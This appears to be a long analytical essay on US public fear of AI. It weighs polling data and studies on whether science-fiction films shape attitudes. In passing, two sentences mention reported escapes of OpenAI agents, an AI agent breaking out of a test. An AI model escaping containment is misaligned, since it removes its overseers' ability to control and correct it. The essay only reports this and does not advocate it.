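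The table compares four of the polls that asked the public about AI in September. Politico's figures come from The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), and CNN's come from a Korean news report, *미국인 10명 중 9명 "AI, 기대보다 우려"* (Kim, 2026). The other figures come from Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) and from Quinnipiac University itself.

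| Poll | When | Adults | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First for Politico | 13–15 September | 2,064 | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| SSRS for CNN | 16–17 September | 1,206 | AI one day surpassing human intelligence | 88% concerned, 12% excited |
| Ipsos for Reuters | 17–20 September | 1,277 | AI's present effect on society | 39% negative, 11% positive |
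| Quinnipiac University | Published 30 September | National sample | Future AI potentially threatening human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but want to slow AI development rather than stop it. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% of respondents to an October AP-NORC poll said AI was developing too fast.

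CNN's 88% is the highest figure, but it measures concern about machines surpassing people rather than killing them. It may also reflect a more general unease. Kim reports that 87% of the same respondents were concerned about the construction of data centres, and 82% about AI fundamentally changing the way people live. If takeover stories explained the 88%, we might expect far fewer people to worry about data centres.

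CNN's respondents also seem to have had no middle option, since 88% and 12% add up to 100%. Pew Research Center offered one in June 2026, when it asked 3,488 adults how they felt about the increased use of AI in daily life. It found that 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. Among those who chose a side, 85% were more concerned (52 out of 61), which is close to CNN's figure. Much of the gap between 52% and 88% could therefore come from the answer options.

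People who worry about human survival may be thinking of human misuse of AI rather than a robot uprising. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more worried about autonomous AI agents. Extinction ranks low among people's strongest worries about AI. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult citizens that spring and found that 63% were very concerned about deepfakes (convincing fake video and audio), 57% about a decline of human oversight in decision-making and 45% about the replacement of jobs, but only 18% about AI ending the human race.

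In the Chapman University Survey of American Fears, fear of AI harming the political process ranked third and fear of it harming the economy ranked seventh. *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI* (Tangermann, 2026), an article on the technology site Futurism, reported these results beneath a picture of a robot with guns, though neither fear was about armed robots.

### A study that found little fear

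In March 2026, the psychology news site PsyPost published *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026). The article described a study by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano in which most participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". Four days later, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) reported that 80% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about AI.

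The study was much older than the headline. Guingrich and Graziano had recruited their 402 participants, none over 65, in June 2023 through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. They also randomly assigned some participants to talk to a chatbot for at least ten minutes before answering, and a harmless conversation may have made a takeover seem less likely. The researchers limited their conclusion to "this moment in time".

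But the study's date explains less of the gap than it seems to. In April 2023, two months before the study, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. When YouGov asked again in spring 2026, the figure was 45%. Most people did not express this fear in either year, so the finding in the headline is consistent with polls from the time of the study and was still defensible when PsyPost reported it.

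Question wording probably has a large effect on how many people report fear of AI. In YouGov's December 2025 survey, 77% were concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity, but less than four months later only 45% were concerned that it would end the human race. A threat can fall well short of extinction, and it is easier to agree that something could happen than that it will.

Suppose that Marta, the bookkeeper, thinks there is a 2% chance that AI will kill everybody. She could tell Quinnipiac that she is somewhat concerned, because even a 2% chance is terrible. She could also disagree with the statement that she worries about AI taking over the world, because she expects it not to happen and rarely thinks about it. Both answers would be honest, but a journalist could use them to support opposite headlines about whether fear of AI is widespread.

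A commenter on *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out a related problem: YouGov's "how concerned" question is ambiguous. Some people may answer based on how likely they think extinction is, and others based on how bad it would be. Almost everyone would agree that it would be very bad, so the second group would raise the figure for concern without believing that the danger is real.

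People also agree with statements that are hard to reconcile. Android Central (2025) reported on a YouGov survey of 1,770 adults for Yahoo and wrote in its headline that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day. In the same survey, 61% thought it likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence. If "most" means more than half, at least 11% of respondents must have accepted both statements. They might have been thinking of an AI that is less intelligent than humans but controls nuclear missiles, or some may have agreed with whatever they read.

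People's answers are more positive when they are asked whether they like AI. In July 2026, the polling firm HarrisX found that 56% of registered voters had a favourable view of AI and 36% an unfavourable one (Barrab, 2026, *Most American voters have favorable view of AI*). A voter who likes using a chatbot for boring paperwork can still fear what later AI systems might do.

### The trend since 2021

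Because wording matters so much, only repeated questions can show whether fear has grown. Our World in Data observes that long-running, comparable data on opinion about AI are rare, and Pew's question is one of the best available. Knight (2026, *Pew survey*) reports that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026.

Nearly all of that increase came in a few months. Pew's figure was still 38% in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, but reached 52% by August 2023. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since. In Britain, YouGov (2023) had been asking about threats to human survival for six years when the share of people who named AI as a top threat also rose suddenly, by ten points. YouGov linked the rise to ChatGPT and to a public statement in which senior figures in AI compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics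 and nuclear war.

The fear of extinction has followed a different course in the United States. YouGov repeated its question about the end of the human race in November 2023, when it surveyed 1,989 adults, and in late 2024, when MarketingProfs reported the result. YouGov (2025) then asked the question twice more before the 2026 survey.

| When YouGov asked | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race |
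|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 45% |

The surveys since 2024 that give their sample size each had about 1,100 respondents and a margin of error of about four points. Two of them must therefore differ by at least five or six points before chance is an unlikely explanation. The rise from 36% to 45% is larger than that, but the last step, from 43% to 45%, could be due to chance. Overall, concern fell after 2023 and then returned to its starting level. The latest survey came before news of OpenAI's escaped agents, so it doesn't measure reactions to them.

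In April 2023, when the surveyed share of Americans concerned that AI might cause human extinction was at its highest, YouGov found that even more were concerned about each of at least four other possible causes.

Small monthly changes in poll results get too much attention. Reuters reported in September 2026 that a new high of 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect, up from 36% in August. Each poll had a margin of error of three points, so the increase could easily be chance.

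### Brewer's two interviews

None of these polls covered which films people had watched. The most informative survey that did is *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022), because the same Americans answered it twice. The research organisation NORC surveyed a representative sample of 1,936 adults in March 2020 and reached 1,205 of them again that September.

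In both interviews, people said how strongly they supported the development of AI, public funding for AI research and a complete ban on AI. Brewer and colleagues reversed the scores for the ban question and averaged all three, which gave a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 4 (strong support). In March they also asked how often people watched science fiction, followed technology news and talked about new technology with family, friends or colleagues.

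Brewer and colleagues used the second interview to study change. They ran a regression, which estimates how strongly one factor predicts an outcome while others stay the same. They predicted each person's support in September from their viewing in March, controlling for their support in March, age, education, politics, reliance on technology and several other characteristics. If science fiction gradually turned people against AI, frequent viewers should have become less supportive than otherwise similar people who seldom watched it.

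Each step up in viewing went with a change of 0.02 points in support, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero given the standard error of 0.03. Three steps separate watching less than a few times a month from watching nearly every day, so even at the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, the most frequent viewers would have lost only about a tenth of a point compared with the least frequent. Total television viewing also had a coefficient of 0.02. The study therefore supports neither the all-media nor the single-genre version of cultivation, at least over six months.

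In the March interview, science-fiction viewers were also no more likely to describe AI as dangerous and out of control. Following technology news was a better predictor of attitudes. People became more supportive of AI by 0.10 points for each step up the scale of news use. Brewer and colleagues attribute this to the mostly favourable coverage at the time.

Viewing did predict change when they considered it together with the other two habits. If we count each habit from 0 (less than a few times a month) to 3 (nearly every day), their published coefficients give this formula:

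*change in support for each step of viewing = 0.02 + (0.06 × news) − (0.09 × talk)*

A person with average habits scores 1.6 for news and 1.15 for talk. The formula gives 0.02 + 0.10 − 0.10, so the effects of news and talk cancel out and viewing makes almost no difference. For someone who follows technology news nearly every day but hardly ever talks about technology, each step of viewing adds 0.20 points of support, or 0.6 points over the whole range. For someone with the opposite habits, each step subtracts 0.25 points, or 0.75 over the whole range.

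Brewer and colleagues suggest that favourable news encouraged science-fiction fans to see the helpful robots as realistic and the murderous ones as exaggerated. Conversation may have had the opposite effect because people enjoy talking about menacing machines more than polite ones. Both explanations are guesses, since nobody recorded which films people watched or what they said about them.

The combinations also deserve little weight. Together they raised the share of differences in opinion that the model explained from 48.5% to 49.3%, and Brewer and colleagues warn against overstating them. They had predicted that news and viewing would reinforce each other, but had not predicted the direction of conversation's effect. People who talk about technology every day but follow no news about it are also probably rare.

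People can support AI and still fear it. A viewer of *The Terminator* might support AI research in general but believe that a machine will one day kill us all. Heavy viewers also seem more hostile to autonomous weapons than these results suggest. Brewer and colleagues recommend that future surveys ask about specific fears, including threats to humanity's future.

### Film fans, realistic films and a wider choice of media

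An earlier study, *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them* (Riek, Adams and Robinson, 2011), found that people who had seen more robot films liked robots better. The researchers asked 287 people which of twelve films they had seen and gave them a questionnaire that measures negative attitudes towards robots.

The correlation between the number of films and the score was −0.281. A correlation of −1 would mean that the number of films predicted the score perfectly, and 0 would mean no straight-line relationship. Squaring −0.281 gives 0.08, so differences in film viewing accounted for about 8% of the variation in attitude. Only three individual films, *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *Wall-E*, had a detectable association with the score, and all three had sympathetic robots. People who had seen *The Terminator* or *2001* were not detectably more hostile than those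 who had not.

This counts against the idea that robot films simply frighten people, but the participants were unusual. The researchers recruited 132 of them at a London screening of *Blade Runner*, where people dressed up and explored film sets beforehand, and a robot that imitated faces was in the next room. The other 155 answered online. Riek and colleagues acknowledge that people who enjoy science fiction are probably already interested in technology. As in the invented example at the start, their liking for both films and machines could conceal an effect of the films.

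Films are also difficult to sort by whether they portray robots favorably. Riek and colleagues listed *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* among the negative portrayals, while Brewer and colleagues cited its robots as helpful or even heroic. If researchers count the film as frightening, they will classify even a viewer who cried for its robot boy as someone exposed to a warning about machines.

Viewers' beliefs about a film may matter more than whether they have seen it. Nader and colleagues (2022), in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, combined focus groups with an online survey of Americans. People who thought entertainment depicted AI realistically were more likely to imagine AIs as emotional partners or apocalyptic robots than as surveillance tools or competitors for jobs. But most respondents were optimistic about AI's future.

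That pairing of romance and apocalypse fits the idea that people think about robots using images from films. If films only frightened their viewers, it would be odd for people who trust them to imagine loving a machine. But the survey cannot show which belief came first, and someone who already expects a robot apocalypse has good reason to consider *The Terminator* realistic.

Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Media cultivation of public outlooks on artificial general intelligence*, extended this research to AI that could match people across most intellectual tasks. They separated news from entertainment and described the two as having "diverging cognitive and emotional pathways". The distinction is useful because media can affect people's estimates of the world, which researchers call first-order cultivation, or their attitudes, which they call second-order cultivation. Regular viewers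 of science fiction could become uneasy about such an AI without thinking it more likely to arrive, while regular readers of the news could come to expect it soon without becoming more afraid. A survey that asked only one general question about AI would mix these effects.

### Japan and the United States

If stories shape fear, Japanese people should fear machines less than Americans do, because robots in Japanese fiction are friendlier. Riek and colleagues had participants from many countries but reported no results by nationality. Two of the studies they cite compared countries.

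Bartneck and colleagues (2007, *AI and Society*) gave a longer version of the same questionnaire to 467 people in seven countries. The Americans had the most positive attitudes and the Mexicans the most negative. The Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests. About half of the participants came from online communities devoted to Aibo, Sony's robot dog, so the samples do not represent whole nations. Even so, a large difference in the expected direction should have appeared.

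MacDorman and colleagues (2009), in *Does Japan really have robot mania?*, compared the academic staff of a Japanese university with those of an American one. The Japanese staff reported much more experience with robots. The researchers also measured how readily people associated robots and humans with other things, a method that depends less on what people are willing to say. Both groups associated weapons more strongly with robots than with humans, although they had supposedly grown up with different stories.

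Recent polls about AI better fit the stereotype that Japanese people fear machines less than Americans do. In a 2023 international survey by Ipsos, Japanese respondents were among the least likely to say that AI products made them nervous, while Americans were among the more likely. Stories are only one possible reason. Japan has a shrinking workforce, so people there may see a machine that does someone's job more as help than as competition. Willingness to choose strong answers also varies by country, so two equally worried populations can produce different survey results.

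So the familiar contrast has some support for AI in general but little for robots, the subject of the stories that are supposed to explain it. Results from South Korea make the explanation look even weaker. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, only 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 50% of Americans. Hollywood's robot films are well known in South Korea too, but they have evidently not been enough to produce an American level of concern.

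To test the explanation properly, researchers would need to find out which stories individuals in each country know, and then compare their attitudes with those of people in the same country who do not know those stories. Comparing national averages cannot separate the influence of Doraemon from that of wages, newspapers or trust in government.

### Old films and a recent rise in fear

*The Terminator* was 38 years old when Pew's figure began to rise from 38% to 52%. Few Americans can have seen the film for the first time during those eight months, so it cannot by itself explain the sudden increase. YouGov's results for extinction are even harder to attribute to old films, because concern fell by ten points between April 2023 and the end of 2024 and then recovered, although people had not forgotten the films in the meantime.

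Film viewing also does not easily explain political differences in attitudes to AI. In 2020, Brewer and colleagues found that Republicans were more opposed to AI than Democrats and became still more opposed over the following six months. By September 2026, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The questions were different, so this may not be a complete reversal. But supporters of both parties grew up with much the same films, so a change in what politicians say about AI is a more natural explanation. President Trump has dismissed warnings about existential risk, and The Express Tribune reports that his voters were less likely than Kamala Harris's to see at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity (60% against 70%).

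New films are harder to rule out as a cause. *M3GAN*, about a murderous robot doll, reached American cinemas in January 2023, and the villain of that summer's *Mission: Impossible* film was an AI. Both appeared while concern was rising, but so did ChatGPT, which far more people could try for themselves, and many public warnings from people who build AI. National averages cannot separate the effects of these influences.

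Even if old films do not explain why the recent fear began when it did, they could still have made it spread further. A person who knows *The Terminator* may hear that an AI agent has escaped from a test and immediately imagine the rest of the plot, while someone who has never seen such a film may think of it as an ordinary computer fault.

If this idea is right, fear should rise more after an alarming event among people who already knew the films well than among otherwise similar people who did not. Brewer and colleagues used the right kind of survey, but they interviewed people in March and September 2020, when the public was thinking about a pandemic and few people had noticed anything frightening in AI. Researchers who had recorded a panel's viewing habits before the summer of 2026 and asked the same people about extinction that autumn could test whether heavy viewers' fear had risen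 more.

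## What people say about AI in their own words

A poll with a fixed list of answers can show that someone is "very concerned" about AI, but not what she is picturing. To find that out, researchers have to let people talk or write freely. Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, aged 19 to 23. They wanted the views of laypeople, so they excluded anyone who studied a technical subject or worked in IT. They interviewed 30 of the students between October 2021 and April 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the other 30 between October 2024 and February 2025.

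The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad future involving AI and robots, and a very good one, however unlikely. Separately, they asked what the student expected to happen.

### Citing films and denying their influence

Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction unprompted, although only 15 said they liked it. For many, the first image of a bad future came from *The Terminator*. Others named *The Matrix* or the television series *Black Mirror*, and one answered the question about a bad future with just "Like the Matrix!"

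Some students knew the plots only from jokes, memes and conversation. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." This is a problem for surveys of film viewing, such as the one by Brewer and colleagues, because they would count such a person as rarely watching science fiction.

Eight students said that science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of the eight (88%) had already brought it up themselves. Of the other 52 students, 43 (83%) also brought it up, so the students who denied an influence mentioned science fiction about as often as everyone else. They may not have noticed an influence, or mentioning a film may be a poor sign of one, since a student can cite *The Matrix* as an example of something that will never happen.

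The interviewers' question also encouraged such answers. They did not mention films, but they asked people to describe a terrible future with robots, which is very close to asking for a film plot.

### The imagination gap

Students found it much harder to describe a good future. Many answers were brief and general, such as one student's that healthcare and education would be much better and every country would be safer. The most common hope was for an easier life, with robots that cook, clean and wash the dishes. Students named only a few hopeful examples from science fiction, including *Elysium*, a film in which the rich live on a comfortable space station and leave everyone else on a ruined Earth.

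Vicsek and Pinter use the term "imagination gap" for this difference, because people describe bad AI futures more easily and vividly than good ones. More than half of the students said the bad future was easier to imagine. Vicsek and Pinter attribute the gap to a shortage of hopeful stories rather than a lack of hope. Films give people ready-made plots for a machine uprising, but hardly any for a society in which AI has made life better.

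The gap is clear in the interviews, but its cause is less certain. Good futures may be hard to describe on any subject, because contentment, unlike a disaster, mostly lacks a sequence of events. One student said similarly that there is less potential for drama when everyone is happy. Researchers could test this by asking the same students for the best and worst futures of farming or housing, which have no equivalent of *The Terminator*. If the gap were just as wide for those subjects, films about AI would not be the main explanation.

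Vicsek and Pinter also argue that people who can't picture a good future with AI will find it hard to work towards one, and that their political debates will cover only what to prevent. They recommend backcasting, a method in which a group agrees on a desirable future and then works backwards to the steps that would lead there. The proposal is reasonable, but the interviews did not test whether students with a more detailed utopia would act differently.

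### A takeover in 200 years

The students expected a much milder future than the ones they imagined. Only two considered science fiction highly realistic, and only six called it entirely unrealistic. Most thought the films exaggerated a real problem. One woman first thought of *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner*, but on reflection decided the future would not be like that.

Students typically thought that the very bad futures could come true only in part, and only in 100 to 200 years, at or beyond the end of the 50-to-100-year period the interviewers had asked about. They considered household robots much more achievable. A student who expects the uprising in the 2150s can describe it in frightening detail and still see no reason to act now. Vicsek and Pinter add that people may dismiss real concerns because they sound like films.

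A few students found the films' portrayals of AI so negative that they became more positive about it. Vicsek and Pinter call this a boomerang effect.

The second group of students relied less on science fiction. In 2021 and 2022, several students had used nothing more advanced than assistants like Siri, which they did not regard as real AI. By 2024 many had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney, and they talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions. The earlier students often assumed that machines would not be able to make real art any time soon, while some of the later ones worried that machines were already doing it. Some of the later students also thought the films looked more plausible now that a machine could converse fluently.

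Vicsek and Pinter interviewed different students each time, so some of the change may come from who took part. They do not report how many students in each group mentioned films, so the size of the shift is unknown. Interviews with 60 young, educated people from one city also cannot show how common these views are, even in Hungary.

### Reasons for opposing autonomous weapons

An American survey seems to suggest the opposite. For *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter, 2013), YouGov asked 1,000 Americans how they felt about the trend towards completely autonomous weapons in war. 55% were opposed, most of them strongly, while 26% were in favour and 18% were not sure. YouGov then asked respondents to explain their answers in their own words.

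In an article for the political science site Good Authority, Carpenter wrote that "a very small number" of opponents cited fears of a robot uprising, while the vast majority gave moral and humanitarian reasons. Many thought a human should make any decision to kill. One wrote, "Killing should be subject to conscience which is an attribute machines lack." Others worried about civilians, about who would be responsible for mistakes, or about terrorists hacking the weapons. Supporters mostly wanted to protect American troops.

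Some answers, such as "The whole concept is terrifying," expressed little more than horror. The clearest film reference that Carpenter quoted in openDemocracy's *How scared are people of "killer robots" and why does it matter?* came from an undecided respondent, who thought there was too much room for error, "Or the terminator in real life." Replacing "autonomous weapons" with "killer robots" in the questions barely changed the results.

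Carpenter's articles do not give a percentage for each reason, and the categories depend on judgement. The first Good Authority article counted the fear that a future tyrannical government would use the weapons against Americans as a practical concern. A few months later, Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014) listed tyrannical use among the moral principles. Robot uprisings would probably remain a rare reason under any sensible classification, but the size of the majority who gave moral reasons is less certain.

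Researchers have also argued about how far to trust such explanations. In a post on Duck of Minerva, Carpenter defended asking a neutral question and then inviting people to say why. The political scientist Michael Horowitz replied on the same site, in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), that many people have no settled opinion, so their answers can be unstable. He added that moral attitudes are often unconscious and hard to put into words. If people struggle to explain their moral attitudes, they will probably find it even harder to recognise the influence of a film they saw as teenagers.

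### Imagining a future and justifying an opinion

Both results can be true because the two groups had different tasks. The students had to imagine a future, and films supply vivid scenes. Carpenter's respondents had to justify an opinion, and it is embarrassing to cite a film as the reason. If someone asked Marta, the bookkeeper, for the worst future she can imagine, she could describe Skynet's war. If they asked her the next day why she opposes autonomous weapons, she could say, just as sincerely, that a machine might mistake a child for a soldier.

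The length of the answers matters too. The average transcript in Budapest ran to 4,200 words. If people had a 4% chance of mentioning a film in every hundred words, whatever the question, a conversation of that length would include at least one mention 82% of the time (1 − 0.96⁴²), close to the 50 out of 60 that Vicsek and Pinter found. Among survey comments of twenty words, only about eight in 1,000 would mention a film. The real rates surely vary with the question, but the length of the answers alone could produce a gap this large.

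People also mention films less when they aren't asked to describe a disaster or give a reason. For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and collected nearly 12,000 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024. The most common comparisons were to a tool and a brain, at about 10% each. Comparisons to robots made up 8%, and only some of those referred to the Terminator or another fictional machine.

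Another 6% compared AI to a genie, wizard, fortune-teller, god or figure from folklore, and most did not mean it as a warning. Those who chose a genie mostly had AI's impressive abilities in mind, whereas Norbert Wiener used magical servants to explain how a wish can go wrong. One person chose a fairy godmother who helps with whatever you need. Comparisons with robots became more common during the study, even as more people tried chatbots. Comparisons with teachers and friends also became more common.

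How researchers sort the answers also affects whether references to films appear in the results. Eileen Yam of Pew Research Center told the podcast 80,000 Hours that "a notable share" of people's open-ended responses invoked *The Terminator* and *2001*. But Pew's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) has no category for films in its summary of why 57% of Americans rate the risks of AI as high. The most common main reason in that group was the loss of human skills and connections (27%), followed by harm to accurate information (18%) and doubts about whether people can control AI (17%). An answer that mentioned Skynet would fit best under control, and the percentages would not show that it referred to a film.

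### Fiction as shorthand

About a third of the students interviewed used a film title as shorthand, trusting the interviewer to know what it meant. Vicsek and Pinter took this idea from *Science fiction fears?* (Hughes and Kitzinger, 2008), which reports on 20 focus groups with 133 people in England and Wales. The groups discussed genetically modified (GM) crops, stem cell research and cloning, and nanotechnology (engineering on the scale of molecules). Participants named more than 40 books and films.

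"Frankenstein" came up in about half of the groups, often as shorthand for scientists being arrogant or interfering with nature. Other people used it to make fun of the fear. One woman said "Franken foods" always made her laugh because she pictured monster carrots chasing people down the street.

Hughes and Kitzinger also compared the three technologies and found that the groups worried least about nanotechnology, which had the strongest links to science fiction. They worried most about GM crops, but when asked for fiction about GM plants, participants could suggest little beyond *The Day of the Triffids* and *Jack and the Beanstalk*. This suggests that fiction was not the main source of their fear. British newspapers also linked nanotechnology to fiction more often, with references to fiction in 26% of articles about nanotechnology and 9% of those about GM crops.

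People distrusted GM crops because of what they had heard about large companies, earlier food scandals and the lack of public consultation. They may also worry more about crops because they eat them. Three technologies are too few to establish a rule, but the comparison shows that a technology can remind people of many films without frightening them much.

When participants took a frightening story seriously, they usually supported it with real events, such as the atomic bomb or thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects. Their words would be the same whether the history was their real reason and the film an illustration, or the film frightened them first and they thought of the history later, when they had to defend the fear.

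People can also repeat an idea from a film without naming it. In *The Terminator*, a soldier from the future warns Sarah Connor that the robot feels no pity or remorse and can't be bargained with. One of Carpenter's respondents, who had served in the military, wrote that "A machine has no remorse, no compromise". The resemblance is close, but weapons feel no remorse either, and a former soldier could easily have thought of this without the film. Counting only the films people name would leave out this answer even if the idea did come from one.

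Only one of the 20 groups clearly confused fact with fiction. Its members had never heard of stem cell research and guessed it was about the stems of plants. They took their idea of human cloning entirely from films, and believed a clone would think the same thoughts as the original and blink when the original did. After Kitzinger explained the science, they concluded that fiction had misled them and asked scientists to educate people like them. It is reasonable to say that films supplied the belief in this case, because the group knew almost nothing else about the subject.

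## Experiments with images, labels and fictional stories

In the simplest experiments on science fiction and fear, researchers change only a word or two. In 2013 a writer at Forbes accused campaigners against autonomous weapons of using the phrase "killer robots" as a scare tactic. The tactic would work only if the phrase frightened people more than a plainer one. Charli Carpenter tested this in the 2013 YouGov survey in which 55% of Americans opposed the trend towards such weapons.

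Carpenter explained on Duck of Minerva that YouGov split the 1,000 respondents in half. For a question about letting machines choose targets, one half read dry military wording about weapons and the other read about "lethal robots", which sound more like soldiers than equipment. A second question, about a campaign for a ban, referred to either "fully autonomous weapons" or "killer robots". The answers hardly differed, and most people supported the campaign with either wording.

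With 500 people in each half, chance alone could produce a gap of about six percentage points, so the test rules out a large effect but not one of two or three points. The phrase might also have frightened some people and amused others, and if both reactions were equally common, the two halves would look the same. One reader of the blog suspected that comic-book language would make the issue easier to belittle.

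Carpenter concluded that people fear killer robots because the weapons themselves are frightening, whatever they are called. The test supports the claim that the fear does not depend on the name. It cannot show where the fear comes from, because both halves of the sample included people who had seen *The Terminator*.

Michael Horowitz, in his reply to Carpenter on Duck of Minerva, reported that support for autonomous weapons rises when a survey presents them as more necessary.

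Wording also made little difference in a recent experiment on AI in general. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 718 Americans several pages of articles about AI, written with or without language that makes AI sound human. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to the mechanisms behind them. On nearly every question, including whether humans might lose control of AI, the evidence favoured little or no effect. Another 97 people read articles that warned of catastrophe, and some of their views did change. Readers seem to respond more to a text's claims about AI than to its wording, although Hou and colleagues point out that small effects of wording could build up over years.

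### Reminding people of films

In 2018, Carpenter and Kevin Young, another political scientist, published an experiment that tested the effect of reminding people of films and series, as well as the effect of the label. According to their summary on Good Authority, they asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular films and series they had seen from a list that included several about killer robots. Half answered this question before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so the list primed them, and half answered it afterwards.

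Neither the label nor the reminder had a detectable effect across the whole sample. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and their opposition was stronger if the list came first. This pattern appeared only among the most devoted fans.

The link between watching the films and opposition is only an association, because nobody assigned the films. Fans may differ from other people in age or interest in technology, or people who already distrusted armed machines may have enjoyed films about them.

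The researchers randomly assigned the order of the questions, so if fans who saw the list first were more opposed, the list is the likely cause. This does not show that years of viewing made fans sensitive to the reminder. People who love science fiction may just have more to say about robots once the subject comes up.

A strong effect on fans can be too small to detect in the whole sample. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 respondents are devoted fans, and seeing the list first raises opposition among them from 60% to 80%. If the list affects nobody else, opposition will be only two points higher in the half that sees it first than in the other half, a difference well within the range of chance. Even among fans the evidence would be weak, because the difference between 40 opponents out of 50 and 30 out of 50 is only slightly larger than chance could easily produce. Findings about such small groups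 need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

Carpenter and Young took their results to mean that legitimate fears about the weapons explain American opposition better than scaremongering does. But a list of titles is a weak reminder of science fiction. A question about machines that decide whom to kill could already make many people in both halves of the sample think of *The Terminator*, so the list may add nothing.

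The result for fans also differs from that of Brewer and colleagues, who found in 2020 that frequent viewers of science fiction did not become less supportive of AI. The subject may explain the difference, since many of these films are about armed robots, whereas "AI" also includes software that finds tumours.

### Pictures of menacing machines

Emilia Javorsky recalled that every article about the Future of Life Institute's early campaign on AI had a Terminator in it. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested whether such pictures affect opinion. The experiment was part of a March 2020 survey of 1,936 American adults, which Brewer and colleagues also used to study film viewing.

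All participants read a short definition of AI. Chance then decided which text and which pictures, if any, came with it.

| Text | Pictures |
|---|---|
| None | None |
| Social progress: AI can make people safer and solve many of the world's problems | An Amazon smart speaker and the logo of Apple's Siri |
| Pandora's box: AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity" | Two friendly-looking personal robots |
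| Both of these texts | A Terminator, the Skynet logo and Ultron, the murderous AI of an *Avengers* film |

Every text could appear with every set of pictures, which made 16 combinations with about 120 people in each. Participants then answered the questions that Brewer and colleagues used to measure support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4.

Average support was 2.59 after the hopeful text, 2.55 after both texts, 2.50 after neither and 2.41 after the frightening text. Only the gap between the hopeful and the frightening text was too large to put down to chance. Bingaman and colleagues report that this gap was 0.17 standard deviations, which is small. The standard deviation is a measure of how much people's answers vary. With an effect of that size, a random reader of the hopeful text would be more supportive than a random reader of the frightening one about 55% of the time, compared with 50%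 if the texts made no difference.

The pictures had no detectable effect by themselves, although Bingaman and colleagues had expected those of the Terminator and Ultron to lower support for AI.

The pictures did matter in combination with the text. Support was highest (2.70) among people who saw the hopeful text with the smart speaker and Siri, and lowest (2.22) among those who saw the frightening text with the film villains. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people could not tell what a picture meant until a text with a similar message explained it. A Terminator beside a neutral definition might be a warning, a joke or decoration, and some people will not recognise the Skynet logo. The same picture has an obvious meaning beside a text about the end of humanity, and it gives the reader something to imagine. A threatening picture beside a hopeful text gives the reader two conflicting messages.

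The gap of 0.48 exaggerates the effect because it compares the highest of 16 averages with the lowest. With groups this small, those two would typically differ by about 0.3 even if no text or picture had any effect. However, chance would put the highest average on a friendly pair and the lowest on the frightening one only about once in 120 tries, so the matching probably had some effect.

If this is right, a picture of the Terminator above a cheerful article about medical software does little harm to AI's reputation, but the same picture above a warning could strengthen it. Pintér similarly concluded that science fiction's influence on laypeople depends strongly on context. However, the experiment measured support for AI, not fear of a machine uprising or trust in the people who warn of one. A picture could make a warning more frightening while making its author less credible.

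### Whole stories

A film can absorb people in a way that a picture or a phrase cannot. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues showed students a complete film, either *Robot and Frank*, about an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia and the robot that looks after him, or *Safety Not Guaranteed*, about journalists who interview the inventor of a time machine. Both are science fiction, but only the first is about a robot. They excluded anyone who already knew either film, which left a sample of 56.

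The students who saw the robot film had a much clearer idea of what robots could do for elderly people. They scored an average of one point higher on a five-point scale, and the difference was almost the same about two weeks later. But they were not detectably more willing to use such a robot. Their average willingness was 0.16 points higher, and with so few participants the true effect could have been anything from a fall of about 0.3 to a rise of about 0.7.

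This fits the possibility that a story gives people images to think with but changes their attitudes little. Appel and colleagues put more weight on a chain of associations in their data. Students with a clearer idea of care robots felt that the robots fitted better with their own principles, and students who felt that fit were more willing to use one. Only the first step, from the film to the clearer idea, rests on random assignment, so the later steps could have other explanations, as with the film fans and autonomous weapons. Appel and colleagues also suggest that understanding a technology better can put people off it, which might explain why the film had so little overall effect.

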